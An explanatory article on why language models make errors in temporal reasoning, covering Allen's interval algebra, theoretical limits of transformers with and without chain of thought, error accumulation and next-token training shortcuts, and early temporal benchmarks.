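# Why Language Models Fail at Temporal Reasoning, and Whether Autoregressive Deduction Is the Cause

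## Temporal reasoning, next-token generation and the disputed claim

Temporal reasoning means working out the order, overlap, duration or date of events from stated facts. People do it when they follow a story told out of sequence or count the days left before a deadline. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do it unreliably. They make mistakes on problems that an ordinary computer program solves exactly, and rewording a problem slightly can change their answers.

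Researchers disagree about why language models fail at temporal reasoning. Some argue that a system that generates text one token at a time, from left to right, cannot reliably draw logical conclusions. Others blame how the model reads the text, its training data, the way the tokenizer splits dates, or the tests.

### Three kinds of task

The most familiar task is putting events in order. Zhou, Richardson and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Reasoning on Implicit Events from Distant Supervision*, built a test set called TRACIE out of very short stories. In one, Tom needs braces, wears them for a while and then has them removed. The model must judge whether Tom began to avoid foods he can't eat with braces before the braces came off. He did, but the story never mentions food, so the model has to infer that event before it can place it in order.

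A second task is working out how intervals, or stretches of time with a beginning and an end, relate to each other. Suppose a lecture ends just as a question session begins, and the whole question session falls within a thunderstorm. There are three possible ways the lecture could relate to the storm in time, and a good solver should find all three.

Some temporal reasoning tasks require calculating with dates. *Large Language Models Still Can't Plan* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) reprints a typical item from an older benchmark: yesterday was April 30, 2021, so what is today's date in the form month, day, year? To reach the answer, 05/01/2021, the model must know that April has 30 days, add one day and format the date correctly.

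Most such tests require both extraction and deduction. Extraction turns a text into an event graph, in which the nodes are events and the labelled edges are the temporal relations between them. Deduction derives what must be true from facts already stated. Test sets differ a good deal in how much extraction they leave to the model. *TimeBench* (Chu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a collection of temporal tests, describes TimeQA as questions about passages crowded with dated facts, and TempReason as a set that drops the irrelevant context and leaves structured facts. A wrong answer on TimeQA could come from either extraction or deduction. Because TempReason leaves little to extract, a wrong answer there probably comes from deduction.

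### Intervals, composition and closure

The computer scientist James Allen published the standard algebra for relating time intervals in 1983. It treats every event X as an interval with a start X⁻ and a later end X⁺. Exactly one of thirteen relations holds between any two intervals. These are six relations, their six converses, and "equals", which is its own converse. A relation's converse expresses the same fact with the two intervals in the opposite order.

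| Relation of X to Y | Condition on the endpoints | Converse (Y to X) |
|---|---|---|
| before | X⁺ < Y⁻ | after |
| meets | X⁺ = Y⁻ | met by |
| overlaps | X⁻ < Y⁻ < X⁺ < Y⁺ | overlapped by |
| starts | X⁻ = Y⁻ and X⁺ < Y⁺ | started by |
| during | Y⁻ < X⁻ and X⁺ < Y⁺ | contains |
| finishes | X⁺ = Y⁺ and Y⁻ < X⁻ | finished by |
| equals | X⁻ = Y⁻ and X⁺ = Y⁺ | equals |

Here, "X overlaps Y" means that X starts first and ends inside Y, which is narrower than the everyday meaning. Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* that comparing each endpoint of X with each endpoint of Y gives 81 conceivable patterns, but that two real intervals can produce only the thirteen that make up the set of relations.

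Composition is the basic step of deduction in the algebra. It takes the relation of A to B and the relation of B to C, and finds which relations are possible between A and C. Sometimes only one is possible. For example, if A is before B and B is before C, then A is before C. Sakhawat and colleagues count 97 such cases among the 169 possible combinations. The others allow several relations, and "before" followed by "after" allows all thirteen. Models still make mistakes on these basics. In *QSTRBench*, Cohn and Blackwell (2026) put 195 questions about the interval algebra to 33 models. Twenty-two models answered every question about converses correctly, but none answered all 195 correctly.

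When one composition leaves several candidates, a second line of evidence may narrow them down. For example, the lecturer might show a film clip in the middle of the lecture that ends at the moment the storm begins. We then have four facts about the lecture (A), the question session (B), the storm (C) and the clip (D): A meets B, B is during C, A contains D, and D meets C. We want to find the relation between A and C.

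The first path runs through the question session. The lecture ends when the questions begin, and the questions begin after the storm starts and finish before it stops, so the end of the lecture lies strictly inside the storm. This path doesn't determine when the lecture began. A overlaps C if the lecture began before the storm, starts C if the two began together, and is during C if the lecture began later.

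The second path runs through the clip. The clip lies strictly inside the lecture and ends as the storm begins, so the lecture started before the storm and was still going when the storm began. This time, the lecture may have ended before the storm did (A overlaps C), at the same moment (A is finished by C) or later (A contains C).

Each path leaves three candidates, and only "overlaps" is on both lists. To check this with numbers, let A = [1,5], B = [5,6], C = [3,8] and D = [2,3]. All four facts hold, and A overlaps C because 1 < 3 < 5 < 8.

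Algebraic closure, also known as path consistency, does the same thing for a whole network of intervals. Every pair with no stated relation starts with all thirteen relations as candidates. For each triple of intervals, the procedure composes the relations along the two-step path and removes any candidate for the direct pair that the composition does not allow. When a step has several candidates, the composition is the union of the relations each one permits. The procedure repeats until nothing changes. If any pair has no candidates left, the facts contradict one another. In the example, the procedure also establishes that the clip came before the question session, which nobody had asked about.

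If every stated fact is a single relation, this procedure is enough to decide whether the facts are consistent, a result that *Reasoning about Cardinal Directions between Extended Objects* (2009) credits to Allen. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the facts may be disjunctions, such as "A is before B or meets it", deciding consistency is NP-complete, and no known method is fast in every case. The temporal problems in most tests of language models are of the first, easier kind. Once the facts are in formal form, a symbolic solver, which is an ordinary program that performs exact deduction, makes no errors on these problems.

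There is a shortcut through the example. Written out as endpoints, the four facts form a single line:

A⁻ < D⁻ < D⁺ = C⁻ < B⁻ = A⁺ < B⁺ < C⁺

A solver can read "overlaps" directly from the positions of A and C, without forming or intersecting sets. The need to track several candidates therefore comes partly from the solver's choice of notation.

### Writing one token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An autoregressive model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on all the earlier ones. The probability it gives to a whole sequence of n tokens is a product:

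P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a program picks one and appends it, and the model repeats the calculation on the longer text. The model can write a correction later, but it cannot delete tokens already written.

The formula is an identity of probability theory. Any distribution over texts factors in this way, including that of a hypothetical writer who never makes a logical mistake. So the formula alone cannot show that language models are incapable of deduction. Anyone who blames autoregression needs a further premise, such as that the model can do only a limited amount of computation per token, that early mistakes corrupt everything after them, or that training to predict the next token rewards the wrong thing. Evidence for one of these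 premises need not support the others.

In the storm example, suppose a user asks for a one-word answer. To answer correctly, the model has to make "overlaps" the most probable token immediately after the question, so any work the two paths require must happen in the calculation for that one token. With a chain of thought, meaning intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, the model can list the three candidates from the first path, then the three from the second, and compare them. The answer then depends on text that includes both lists, so if the model mistakenly leaves "overlaps" out of the first list, the answer depends on that mistake too.

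Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought. *A Temporal Reasoning Benchmarking Framework for LRMs* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names the DeepSeek-R1 family and OpenAI's o-series as examples, and describes their output as a thinking process followed by a conclusion. These models are autoregressive in the sense of the formula above. If one of them solves a problem that a plain language model fails to solve, something more specific than writing token by token must explain the plain model's failure.

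Some problems may suit a chain of thought better than others. Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025), in *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, distinguish rules that yield one new fact from rules that yield an "either … or". When each rule yields one fact, a solver can add conclusions to its list of facts one at a time, much as a written chain of thought does. No single derivation reaches the answer when the rules yield alternatives. The solver then has to find all the paths, carry a set of candidates along each of them and intersect the sets, in effect simulating algebraic closure in prose.

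That seems right for a model that works with the thirteen relations and a composition table, which is how Khalid and colleagues pose their problems. It is less clear for a model that first translates everything into endpoints, since the storm problem then becomes one line of inequalities. Khalid and colleagues also test regions in space, which have no starts and ends to translate into.

### Where the claim comes from

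Tran (2026) gives the plainest statement of the autoregressive explanation, though he rejects it. In *Temporal Reasoning Is Not the Bottleneck*, which he posted in May as an independent researcher, he writes that the brittle performance of language models on complex temporal problems is "widely attributed to inherent deficits in autoregressive logical deduction". (Brittleness is a large change in accuracy after a change that leaves a problem's meaning and difficulty the same, though Tran uses the word more loosely.) His introduction goes further, citing two papers for a "pervasive community consensus" that the autoregressive substrate is itself deficient. In his review of related work, he cites a third paper for the statement that the fragility stems from the models' "autoregressive nature".

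None of the three is a study of autoregressive generation as a cause of temporal errors.

The first is *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021), a report on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Its conclusion contains something like the claim. Tasks that call for more complex mathematical or logical reasoning had gained little from making the model larger, and Rae and colleagues suggest that this "may be an inherent property of the language modelling objective", because mathematics is hard to compress, whereas associative facts about the world are easier to learn. That explanation concerns what training rewards, and would apply about as well to a model that learned by filling in blanks in any order. The conjecture does not address temporal reasoning, and they allow that new reasoning abilities might emerge at a larger scale than Gopher's.

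The second is the planning paper by Valmeekam and colleagues. They described a table of coloured blocks to GPT-3, gave it the rules for moving them and an example plan, asked for a plan to reach a new arrangement, and used a program to check the answer. GPT-3 did badly. They say this was not surprising because language models "only provide the most likely text completion" and come with no guarantee about reasoning. This explanation addresses the disputed claim, but they did not test it, which would have required a comparison with a model that generates text some other way.

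The results in PlanBench, a later version of the paper, fit the remark rather poorly. GPT-4 found a correct plan for 206 of 600 problems of the same sort, compared with 41 for the older InstructGPT-3. Both models write token by token, so something else must account for the gap between them. GPT-4 still failed on about two thirds of the problems, and the comparison doesn't explain why.

Tran cites Zhou, Richardson and colleagues, who made TRACIE, for the models' "autoregressive nature". Theirs is the only one of the three papers about temporal reasoning. T5-Large, a pre-trained language model that they trained further on their small training set, judged 67.9% of the statements correctly, where guessing would give about half. They attributed the shortfall to missing commonsense knowledge rather than autoregression, and considered that knowledge too broad for any hand-labelled training set to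 cover. So they mined about 3.5 million pairs of events from Wikipedia, using explicit dates and words such as "before" and "after" to establish the order. After extra training on these pairs, the model reached 76.6% with the same architecture.

The citations therefore do not document a consensus, though the claim may still be true and does have adherents. Marín (2025), whom Tran does not cite, writes in *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* that checking temporal constraints takes mechanisms that current autoregressive architectures lack. Tran partly shares this view. The sentence about "autoregressive nature" is in his own voice, and it faults models for processing running text without building an explicit timeline. He seems to reject autoregression as the cause of bad deduction but still consider it a possible cause of bad representation.

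The claim has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that no model that writes token by token can deduce reliably, however it is trained. The weak version is that today's models, which write this way, deduce unreliably. A low score on a deduction test supports the weak version. Only the strong version includes a cause, token-by-token generation, and almost any other cause could also explain a low score.

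### The rival explanations

Tran attributes the failure to faulty extraction of events from unstructured text, and argues that the deduction would succeed if the event graph were correct. He bases this view on a pipeline in which a symbolic solver, not the language model, does the deduction.

Sakhawat and colleagues tested five models, among them DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-Luna, on the whole task. They gave the models 360 English narratives and asked for the interval relation between every pair of events. If a model correctly labels the relations of A to B and B to C, and those two determine the relation of A to C, then getting A to C wrong means it failed to combine premises it already had. Such failures made up only 4.4% of DeepSeek's errors on events two or more sentences apart, and at most 2.8% for the other models in the analysis. Usable premises were scarce only where the models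 made errors. When the models answered correctly, a suitable pair of premises was available 66 to 78% of the time. The researchers conclude that the main problem is extracting the relations from the text.

I̶t̶ ̶i̶s̶

 a reasonable inference, but it has a gap. A model that misplaces one event will get many of that event's relations wrong together, so correct premises will be scarce around the error whether the slip happened in reading or in deducing. The count of errors also includes answers that the scoring program could not read, which makes premises look scarcer still.

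**Gaps in training data or knowledge.** Zhou, Richardson and colleagues attribute the failures to missing knowledge of the world, such as what people with braces avoid eating and for how long. Marín, in addition to his architectural claim, suspects that models have seen too few examples in which the right response is that it is too late to act, because most text that describes a situation goes on to recommend an action. A model could have this second gap even if it knew every fact it needed.

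**Date tokenisation.** Before a model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, largely according to which strings of characters are common. It may therefore split a date in places other than between the year, month and day. According to this explanation, the model has to reassemble the date before calculating with it, and sometimes does so wrongly. This could account for errors in date arithmetic, but it explains little about the lecture and storm examples, which contain no dates.

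Some apparent failures of reasoning may be failures to follow the required answer format. Sakhawat and colleagues asked for the relations as a square table with one row per event, and their scoring program discarded any row with the wrong number of symbols. This removed 40% of DeepSeek's answers, even though more than three quarters of its faulty rows were off by exactly one symbol. Under this rule, DeepSeek's accuracy was 15.5 percentage points lower than that of a program that always answers "before". When a second program recovered the answers whose position in a faulty row was still certain, DeepSeek matched that baseline without any new calls to the model. A defender of the autoregressive explanation could argue that token-by-token generation makes a model likely to lose count in a long row. That may be true, but miscounting symbols is not an error in deduction.

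Khalid and colleagues gave models the same kind of puzzle in two algebras, Allen's for time and one for regions in space, which has eight relations such as touching or partly overlapping. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini did well in both when one path led to the answer, and much worse in both when it had to combine several paths. If that is the usual pattern, models have a general difficulty with many-step relational problems rather than a specific difficulty with time.

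This last explanation is compatible with the autoregressive one. Token-by-token generation isn't specific to temporal problems, so a defender of the strong claim should expect models to struggle with space too, and could argue that autoregression is why many-step problems are hard. Distinguishing the two explanations requires testing a model that generates text in some other way on the same puzzles. Several of these explanations can be true at once, and their relative importance may well differ between a story about braces and a date calculation.

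### What each explanation predicts

Experimenters can test the explanations separately by changing one factor and holding the rest fixed. They can state the facts formally, so that the model does not have to extract them from text, or reword a problem without changing the deduction it requires. They can also train the same architecture on new data to see how much of the failure was due to learning. The most direct test of the strong claim is to change the architecture, for example to a masked diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in positions in any order over several passes. This test is also the hardest to control, because models with different architectures usually differ in size and training data as well.

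The table gives the prediction of each explanation on the assumption that it names the main cause of the errors.

| Main cause | Facts stated formally | Wording changes, meaning the same | Training data change, architecture the same | Architecture changes, data the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive deduction | Errors remain | Small effect while the deduction is the same | Little gain, above all on problems longer than those in training | Errors fall when the model no longer writes left to right |
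| Faulty extraction | Errors nearly vanish | Large effect when the text becomes harder to read | Gains from practice in finding events in text | Little effect |
| Gaps in training data or knowledge | Errors fall if the model lacked knowledge of the world; they remain if it lacked practice in deducing | Large effect when the new wording is rare in the training text | Large gains | Little effect |
| Date tokenisation | Errors fall if plain numbers or an explicit order replace the dates | Large effect from a new date format, small effect from other rewording | Some gains on the date formats in the new data | Errors fall with a different tokeniser, whatever the order of writing |
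| Test format | Errors remain as long as the answer format does | Large effect from a new answer format or scoring rule | Gains from practice in the format | Little effect, unless the new model copes better with the format |
| General many-step relational difficulty | Errors remain and grow with the number of paths, in space as in time | Small effect | Gains on problem sizes in the training data, few beyond them | Errors remain unless the new design is better at combining paths |

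## What theory says about deduction by next-token generation

The claim that autoregressive deduction is deficient could mean any of four things. The model may do too little computation per token. Its errors may accumulate until a long derivation almost certainly contains one. Training it to predict the next token may teach it shortcuts instead of deduction. Or writing from left to right may prevent it from revising its conclusions. The theoretical results on these four claims differ considerably, though the claims are easy to confuse.

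### Too little computation per token

Almost all large language models are transformers, neural networks that pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets each position in the text draw on information from earlier positions. A model with 80 layers does 80 rounds of processing before it produces the first token of its answer, whether the question is about four events or four hundred.

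Theorists compare transformers with logic circuits to find out what this rules out. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the results. If a transformer's numbers have limited precision, as they do on real hardware, then without a chain of thought it can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with constant depth (the longest path from an input to the output) and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the size of the input.

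Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, list problems that lie outside TC⁰ if TC⁰ is strictly smaller than certain classes that contain it, as most complexity theorists believe. One is deciding whether a path leads from one node of a directed graph to another. Questions about temporal order can take this form, with each stated fact "X is before Y" as an arrow from X to Y. If the facts are consistent, "A is before C" follows from them exactly when a chain of arrows leads from A to C. (Consistent facts never produce a loop of arrows, but under the same assumption the path problem is outside TC⁰ even without loops.) So if the assumption holds, no transformer that has to answer immediately can get every such question right at every size.

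The assumption behind this result is unproved. As Kolaitis and Sengupta note, it is still open whether TC⁰ contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The result also concerns problems that grow without limit, so any given transformer must fail at some size, but that size could be far beyond anything in a test. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, cites a proof that the number of layers needed to trace a simple chain grows only with the logarithm of its length, so doubling the chain takes only a few more layers. A shortage of layers therefore seems unlikely to explain why a model with dozens of them fails on a chain of five events.

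A chain of thought lets a model compute in more sequential steps, because the whole stack of layers runs again for every token. Each token the model writes becomes an input to the bottom layer on the next run, so later computation can build on a result from the top of the stack. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call this an increase in "effective depth", which grows with the length of the chain. Only the written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, so the intermediate results have to be in the text.

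Feng and colleagues studied two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve either task by answering directly unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof relies on an unproved assumption about TC⁰. However, a transformer with five layers and constant width can evaluate expressions of any length if it writes out the intermediate steps.

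Merrill and Sabharwal give a more general result. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of steps the model writes before answering. CoT(t(n)) is the class of problems that some transformer can solve with that many steps, and TIME(t(n)) is the class that a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, can solve in that much time. Leaving out logarithmic factors on the right-hand side,

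TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

A transformer can carry out one step of a Turing machine for each step it writes, and a Turing machine can simulate the transformer with a roughly quadratic slowdown. What the transformer can compute depends on how many steps it may write.

| Steps written before the answer | What some transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Little or nothing more |
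| Proportional to n | Also every problem that a finite-state machine can solve |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, 2026) has since proved that once transformers are allowed at least n steps, even a slight increase in the exponent, say from n² to n^2.01, lets them solve problems they couldn't solve before. Unlike the limits on immediate answers, this result needs no unproved assumption about complexity classes.

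Interval reasoning by algebraic closure takes a number of checks that grows at most with the cube of the number of intervals. For n intervals, the procedure works with n(n−1)/2 pairs. Each pair starts with at most thirteen candidate relations, so the procedure can remove candidates from it at most thirteen times. After each removal, it has to re-check the n−2 triples that contain the pair. The total is therefore at most 13 × n(n−1)/2 × (n−2) checks, or about 44,000 for 20 intervals.

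Cubic time is polynomial, so there is a transformer that can do this kind of temporal deduction by writing out its steps when every stated relation is definite. Marc Vilain and Henry Kautz showed in 1986 that the problem is NP-complete when facts can be disjunctive, so a transformer that writes polynomially many steps cannot solve every case unless P = NP. The same limit applies to any polynomial-time program, so it is not specific to writing one token at a time. Khalid and colleagues used only definite facts in their puzzles.

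These results establish only what some transformer could do. Merrill and Sabharwal prove theirs by describing suitable weights for a transformer with idealised attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. Training might never produce those weights. Feng and colleagues did train small transformers, on their two tasks and on two standard problems from algorithm textbooks. Models that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy. Models trained on enough worked solutions learned to write correct ones, and performed well on inputs longer than those in training. That is encouraging, but these models were trained on a great many demonstrations of the right procedure, and ordinary text probably contains very few worked examples of algebraic closure.

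### Errors that accumulate

The best-known argument against autoregressive models comes from Yann LeCun, who was then Meta's chief AI scientist and who put it forward in 2023. Suppose that each token has a probability e of being wrong. One token is right with probability 1−e, two are both right with probability (1−e)², and n are all right with probability

P(all n tokens right) = (1−e)ⁿ

With e = 0.01 and n = 100, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 tokens it is about 1 in 23,000. However small e is, the probability goes to zero as the text gets longer.

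The argument assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every token, and that the model can never correct one. It also counts any departure from one correct text as an error, although most answers can be worded in many acceptable ways.

Whether errors are independent matters less than it seems. Let eᵢ be the probability of an error at token i when all earlier tokens are correct. The probability that the whole text is correct is then exactly (1−e₁)(1−e₂)…(1−eₙ), even if errors depend on each other. The product approaches zero as the text gets longer because eᵢ is assumed to stay at 1%. A model could have the same average error rate per token and still get 99 out of 100 answers entirely right, if it made all its errors in the one answer where it had misunderstood the question.

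Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reply along these lines. They divide the tokens into a few "key" tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which local grammar and wording largely determine. With k key tokens, the formula becomes

P(correct) ≈ (1−e_key)ᵏ × (1−e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They cite measurements that put the key tokens at 5 to 10% of the text, and argue that e_non, the error rate on the other tokens, approaches zero as context builds up. If every token in a 100-token text has a 1% chance of being wrong, the whole text has a 37% chance of being correct. If only 9 key tokens carry that risk and the others are never wrong, the chance rises to 91%.

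Arbuzov and colleagues describe their model as a synthesis of other people's results, and they have not fitted it to data. They also assume that k grows more slowly than the text, or stops growing. This may be true of an essay that elaborates on a few decisions, but it is much less plausible for the long deductions at issue here, in which nearly every composition step contributes a fact that the answer needs.

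In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how the error rate changes over a long task. They gave models a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to common words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, which takes no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without intermediate steps, even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

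The error rate per turn rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the model did on turn 100, and this happened in larger models too. The constant-error formula therefore overestimated these models' accuracy, because one error made the next more likely.

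But when Sinha and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which they had learned through reinforcement learning, the effect disappeared, even though the models still wrote one token at a time. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. In a separate test, GPT-5 could do up to 2,176 additions in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. If the simple formula held, this would imply an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per addition.

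If the model can recover from errors, a long derivation can still be on track even when errors are common. Suppose a sound derivation goes wrong with probability 1% at each step, and one that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability 10%. Then the probability of being on track never falls below 0.10/(0.01 + 0.10), or about 91%, at any length. If the chance of recovery is only 0.1%, that minimum drops to about 9%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses this kind of model and likewise treats the simple power formula as only a baseline. The outcome depends mainly on how often the system detects an error and recovers from it.

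In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) measured how often a language model recovers from a wrong step in its reasoning. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had solved correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning to a wrong one, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On school arithmetic problems, only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, compared with 22.3% on exam questions that test knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning problems. On the arithmetic problems, the model mostly continued as if the wrong step were not there. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed the wrong steps less often.

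The assumption that errors are uncorrectable is therefore false, though it is closer to the truth on harder problems. Jia and Mu's test was also fairly easy, since the errors came from outside and the model had already shown that it could solve the problem. Models do worse with their own mistakes. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) traces failed self-correction in four open models mainly to a failure to detect the error. Even with the error's location, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, reports a comparison in which GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its own errors without outside help, while a much more accurate model corrected only 16.7%. One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to correct.

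Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that deduction by next-token generation has a limit that more training cannot raise. They asked twelve models to reorder a row of up to 16 items by swapping neighbours. Accuracy fell below 50% once the shortest solution took between 19 and 31 swaps, depending on the model. They attribute this to an error rate that grows with each step, as attention is spread more thinly over a longer text. For GPT-4o, their fitted error rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points per step, reaching 4% at step 20.

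They then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 5,000 worked solutions of optimal length. This raised its accuracy on puzzles that needed more than 20 swaps by only 0.9 percentage points. Models given access to an exact search program got 76 to 94% of answers correct, compared with 17 to 42% for written reasoning alone.

This is evidence that some failures are hard to fix, but it doesn't establish an architectural limit. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned only one model, and a small one. The spreading of attention that they measured directly accounts for only about 11% of the growth in error that their formula requires. OpenAI's o3-mini also reached a greater depth than the larger o3, which they attribute to how it reasons rather than its architecture. GPT-5's 2,176 additions rule out a general limit of a few dozen steps. Addition is easier, though, since a model can add numbers in any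 order and combine the subtotals, whereas the effect of a swap depends on the swaps before it. Interval reasoning probably lies somewhere between the two.

### An objective that teaches shortcuts

The accumulation argument assumes that a trained model is nearly always right about the next token. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, question this. They distinguish generating text token by token from learning by next-token prediction, and argue that the learning can fail on its own. A program that checks the output and backs up after each mistake could rescue a model that learned a good plan and slips while writing it out, but not one that never learned the plan.

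Language models normally learn by teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token in a training text from the correct tokens before it, not from its own earlier predictions. When it learns the third step of a solution, it sees the correct first and second steps. Sometimes these give away so much that the model can predict the third step without understanding the problem.

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed the path-star task to show this. The graph is a star, with several arms leading out from a central start node. The model receives a shuffled list of the edges, the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path from start to goal. For example, if the two arms are 1→4→7→3 and 1→9→5→8 and the goal is 8, the correct answer is 1, 9, 5, 8.

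Only the choice between 4 and 9 is difficult. The model has to trace the path back from 8 to 5 to 9 before writing anything. Once it has written 9, the rest is trivial, because the list contains exactly one edge leading away from each of 9 and 5. Under teacher forcing, the model always has the correct 9 in its input when it learns to predict 5, so it learns to look up the next edge, which is enough for every token after the choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's reactions.

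Because of the shortcut, the model can learn to look ahead from only one token in the answer, the 9, and in practice that isn't enough. The trained model picks an arm at random and then follows it perfectly. It fails on graphs of the same size and type as those in its training data, so the failure isn't due to a harder test.

The chain rule of probability implies that some next-token predictor solves the task, but training with teacher forcing did not produce one. Bachmann and Nagarajan saw the same failure in Mamba, which doesn't rely on attention, and this suggests that the transformer architecture is not the cause. Training the model to predict several future tokens without seeing the correct earlier ones solved the problem in some settings.

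Frydenlund showed, in a paper at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, that next-token training can teach a model to look ahead. If it never could, that would be strong support for the autoregressive explanation. The paper uses decoder-only models, the type of transformer behind most chatbots. Small models of this type failed on the original form of the task, even with graphs of nine nodes, but learned it after any one of several changes to their training.

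One change hid or replaced some of the correct earlier tokens during training, so the model could not rely on looking up a single edge. Another sometimes placed the goal partway along an arm. The model needs to look back only one edge for a goal one step from the start and two edges for a goal two steps away, so it can build up to the full problem. Training on arms of different lengths worked for a similar reason, as did training on certain branching trees and then testing on stars. Most of these methods kept ordinary teacher forcing and next-token prediction.

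Frydenlund concludes that the models had lacked smaller versions of the problem to learn from. Some of the successful changes left the shortcut available, so blocking it was not essential. Choosing an arm was not the real difficulty either, since the model also nearly always failed at a variant that required it to match the two ends of each arm without choosing between arms.

The successes were on small graphs, with at most five arms of at most 15 nodes, and each method stopped working as the graphs grew. Frydenlund also cites other researchers who met the same problem with more general graphs. So next-token training can teach search, but it may still be a poor way to learn large search problems.

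This makes the content and layout of the training text important for temporal reasoning. A text that states its conclusion before its reasons might cause a similar problem, because the model would learn to produce reasons after seeing the conclusion. The Gopher report's conjecture about the language modelling objective is a related objection, although it does not involve a shortcut. Both objections apply less directly to reasoning models, because reinforcement learning rewards them for reaching a correct answer from their own earlier steps rather than for matching the next token of someone else's text.

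### Writing in one direction

According to *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026), an early error "cannot be rolled back by the model itself" and may spread through the rest of the reasoning. The model can't remove tokens it has already generated, but it can write a correction. Whether that is enough depends on how later steps use the text.

Transformers can provably simulate Turing machines, even though a Turing machine overwrites symbols on its tape and a language model can only add to its text. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain that the transformer writes each change to the tape as a new token. To read a cell, it uses attention to find the most recent change to that cell. The growing text can therefore serve the same purpose as rewritable memory.

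The storm example works the same way. The model might write down the three candidates from the first path, then, after the second path, write that only "overlaps" remains. The longer list is still in the text, but if the model uses the latest entry for each pair of events, it has in effect revised the list. It can also abandon a whole line of reasoning by writing that an assumption led to a contradiction and starting again from an earlier point.

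But every revision makes the text longer, and real models can handle only so much. The old entry also remains visible, and a trained model may fail to ignore it, as the models without thinking mode did in Sinha and colleagues' experiment with false histories. An outside program can avoid both problems by deleting the bad passage and letting the model try again from there.

A model cannot revise an answer that it has already delivered. If the user asks for a single word, or for the relation before the explanation, the model commits to an answer before any written reasoning can help. An agent that has already sent an email or booked the wrong date is in the same position. The order of writing does cause errors in these cases, but letting the model reason before it answers or acts prevents most of them.

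The left-to-right order also affects how a model processes its input. In a decoder-only model, each position can draw only on earlier positions, so the model processes the first sentence of a story without information from the second. Later positions can combine the two, but this may be harder to learn. In Frydenlund's experiments, the path-star task became learnable on small graphs when the edges of each arm appeared in their natural order, even though the arms were still mixed together. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that, without a chain of thought, transformers that can attend to positions in both directions are strictly more powerful than those that can attend only to earlier ones. Masked diffusion language models, which do not generate text from left to right, can be used to test how much this matters in practice.

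### Which claims survive

The claim about computation holds for a model that must answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps. Under standard complexity assumptions, such a model cannot follow chains of "before" relations of every length, but the theory does not show that ordinary tests reach this limit. The limit disappears for problems with definite facts if the model can write enough steps.

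The claim about the training objective holds only in a weaker form. Next-token training can teach a model a shortcut even when a solution exists, as in the path-star task, but different training data can also prevent this. The other two claims do not hold in general. The rate at which errors accumulate depends on the model and how often it recovers from them, and no theorem determines either rate. A model that can only add to its text can still revise its conclusions before it gives its answer.

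None of this supports the strong version of the autoregressive explanation, that no model writing token by token can deduce reliably. It also doesn't show that any existing model deduces well. In theory, a transformer can carry out algebraic closure without error, but whether training produces anything like it is an empirical question.

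## Benchmark scores: where models fail and where they have improved

A transformer can in principle carry out long temporal deductions. To measure how well existing models do this, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Among the early ones, *TimeBench* sorted its tests into symbolic, commonsense and event-level reasoning, and TRAM covered the order, duration and frequency of events as well as arithmetic. In *TIME*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2025) considered TRAM too easy for current models.

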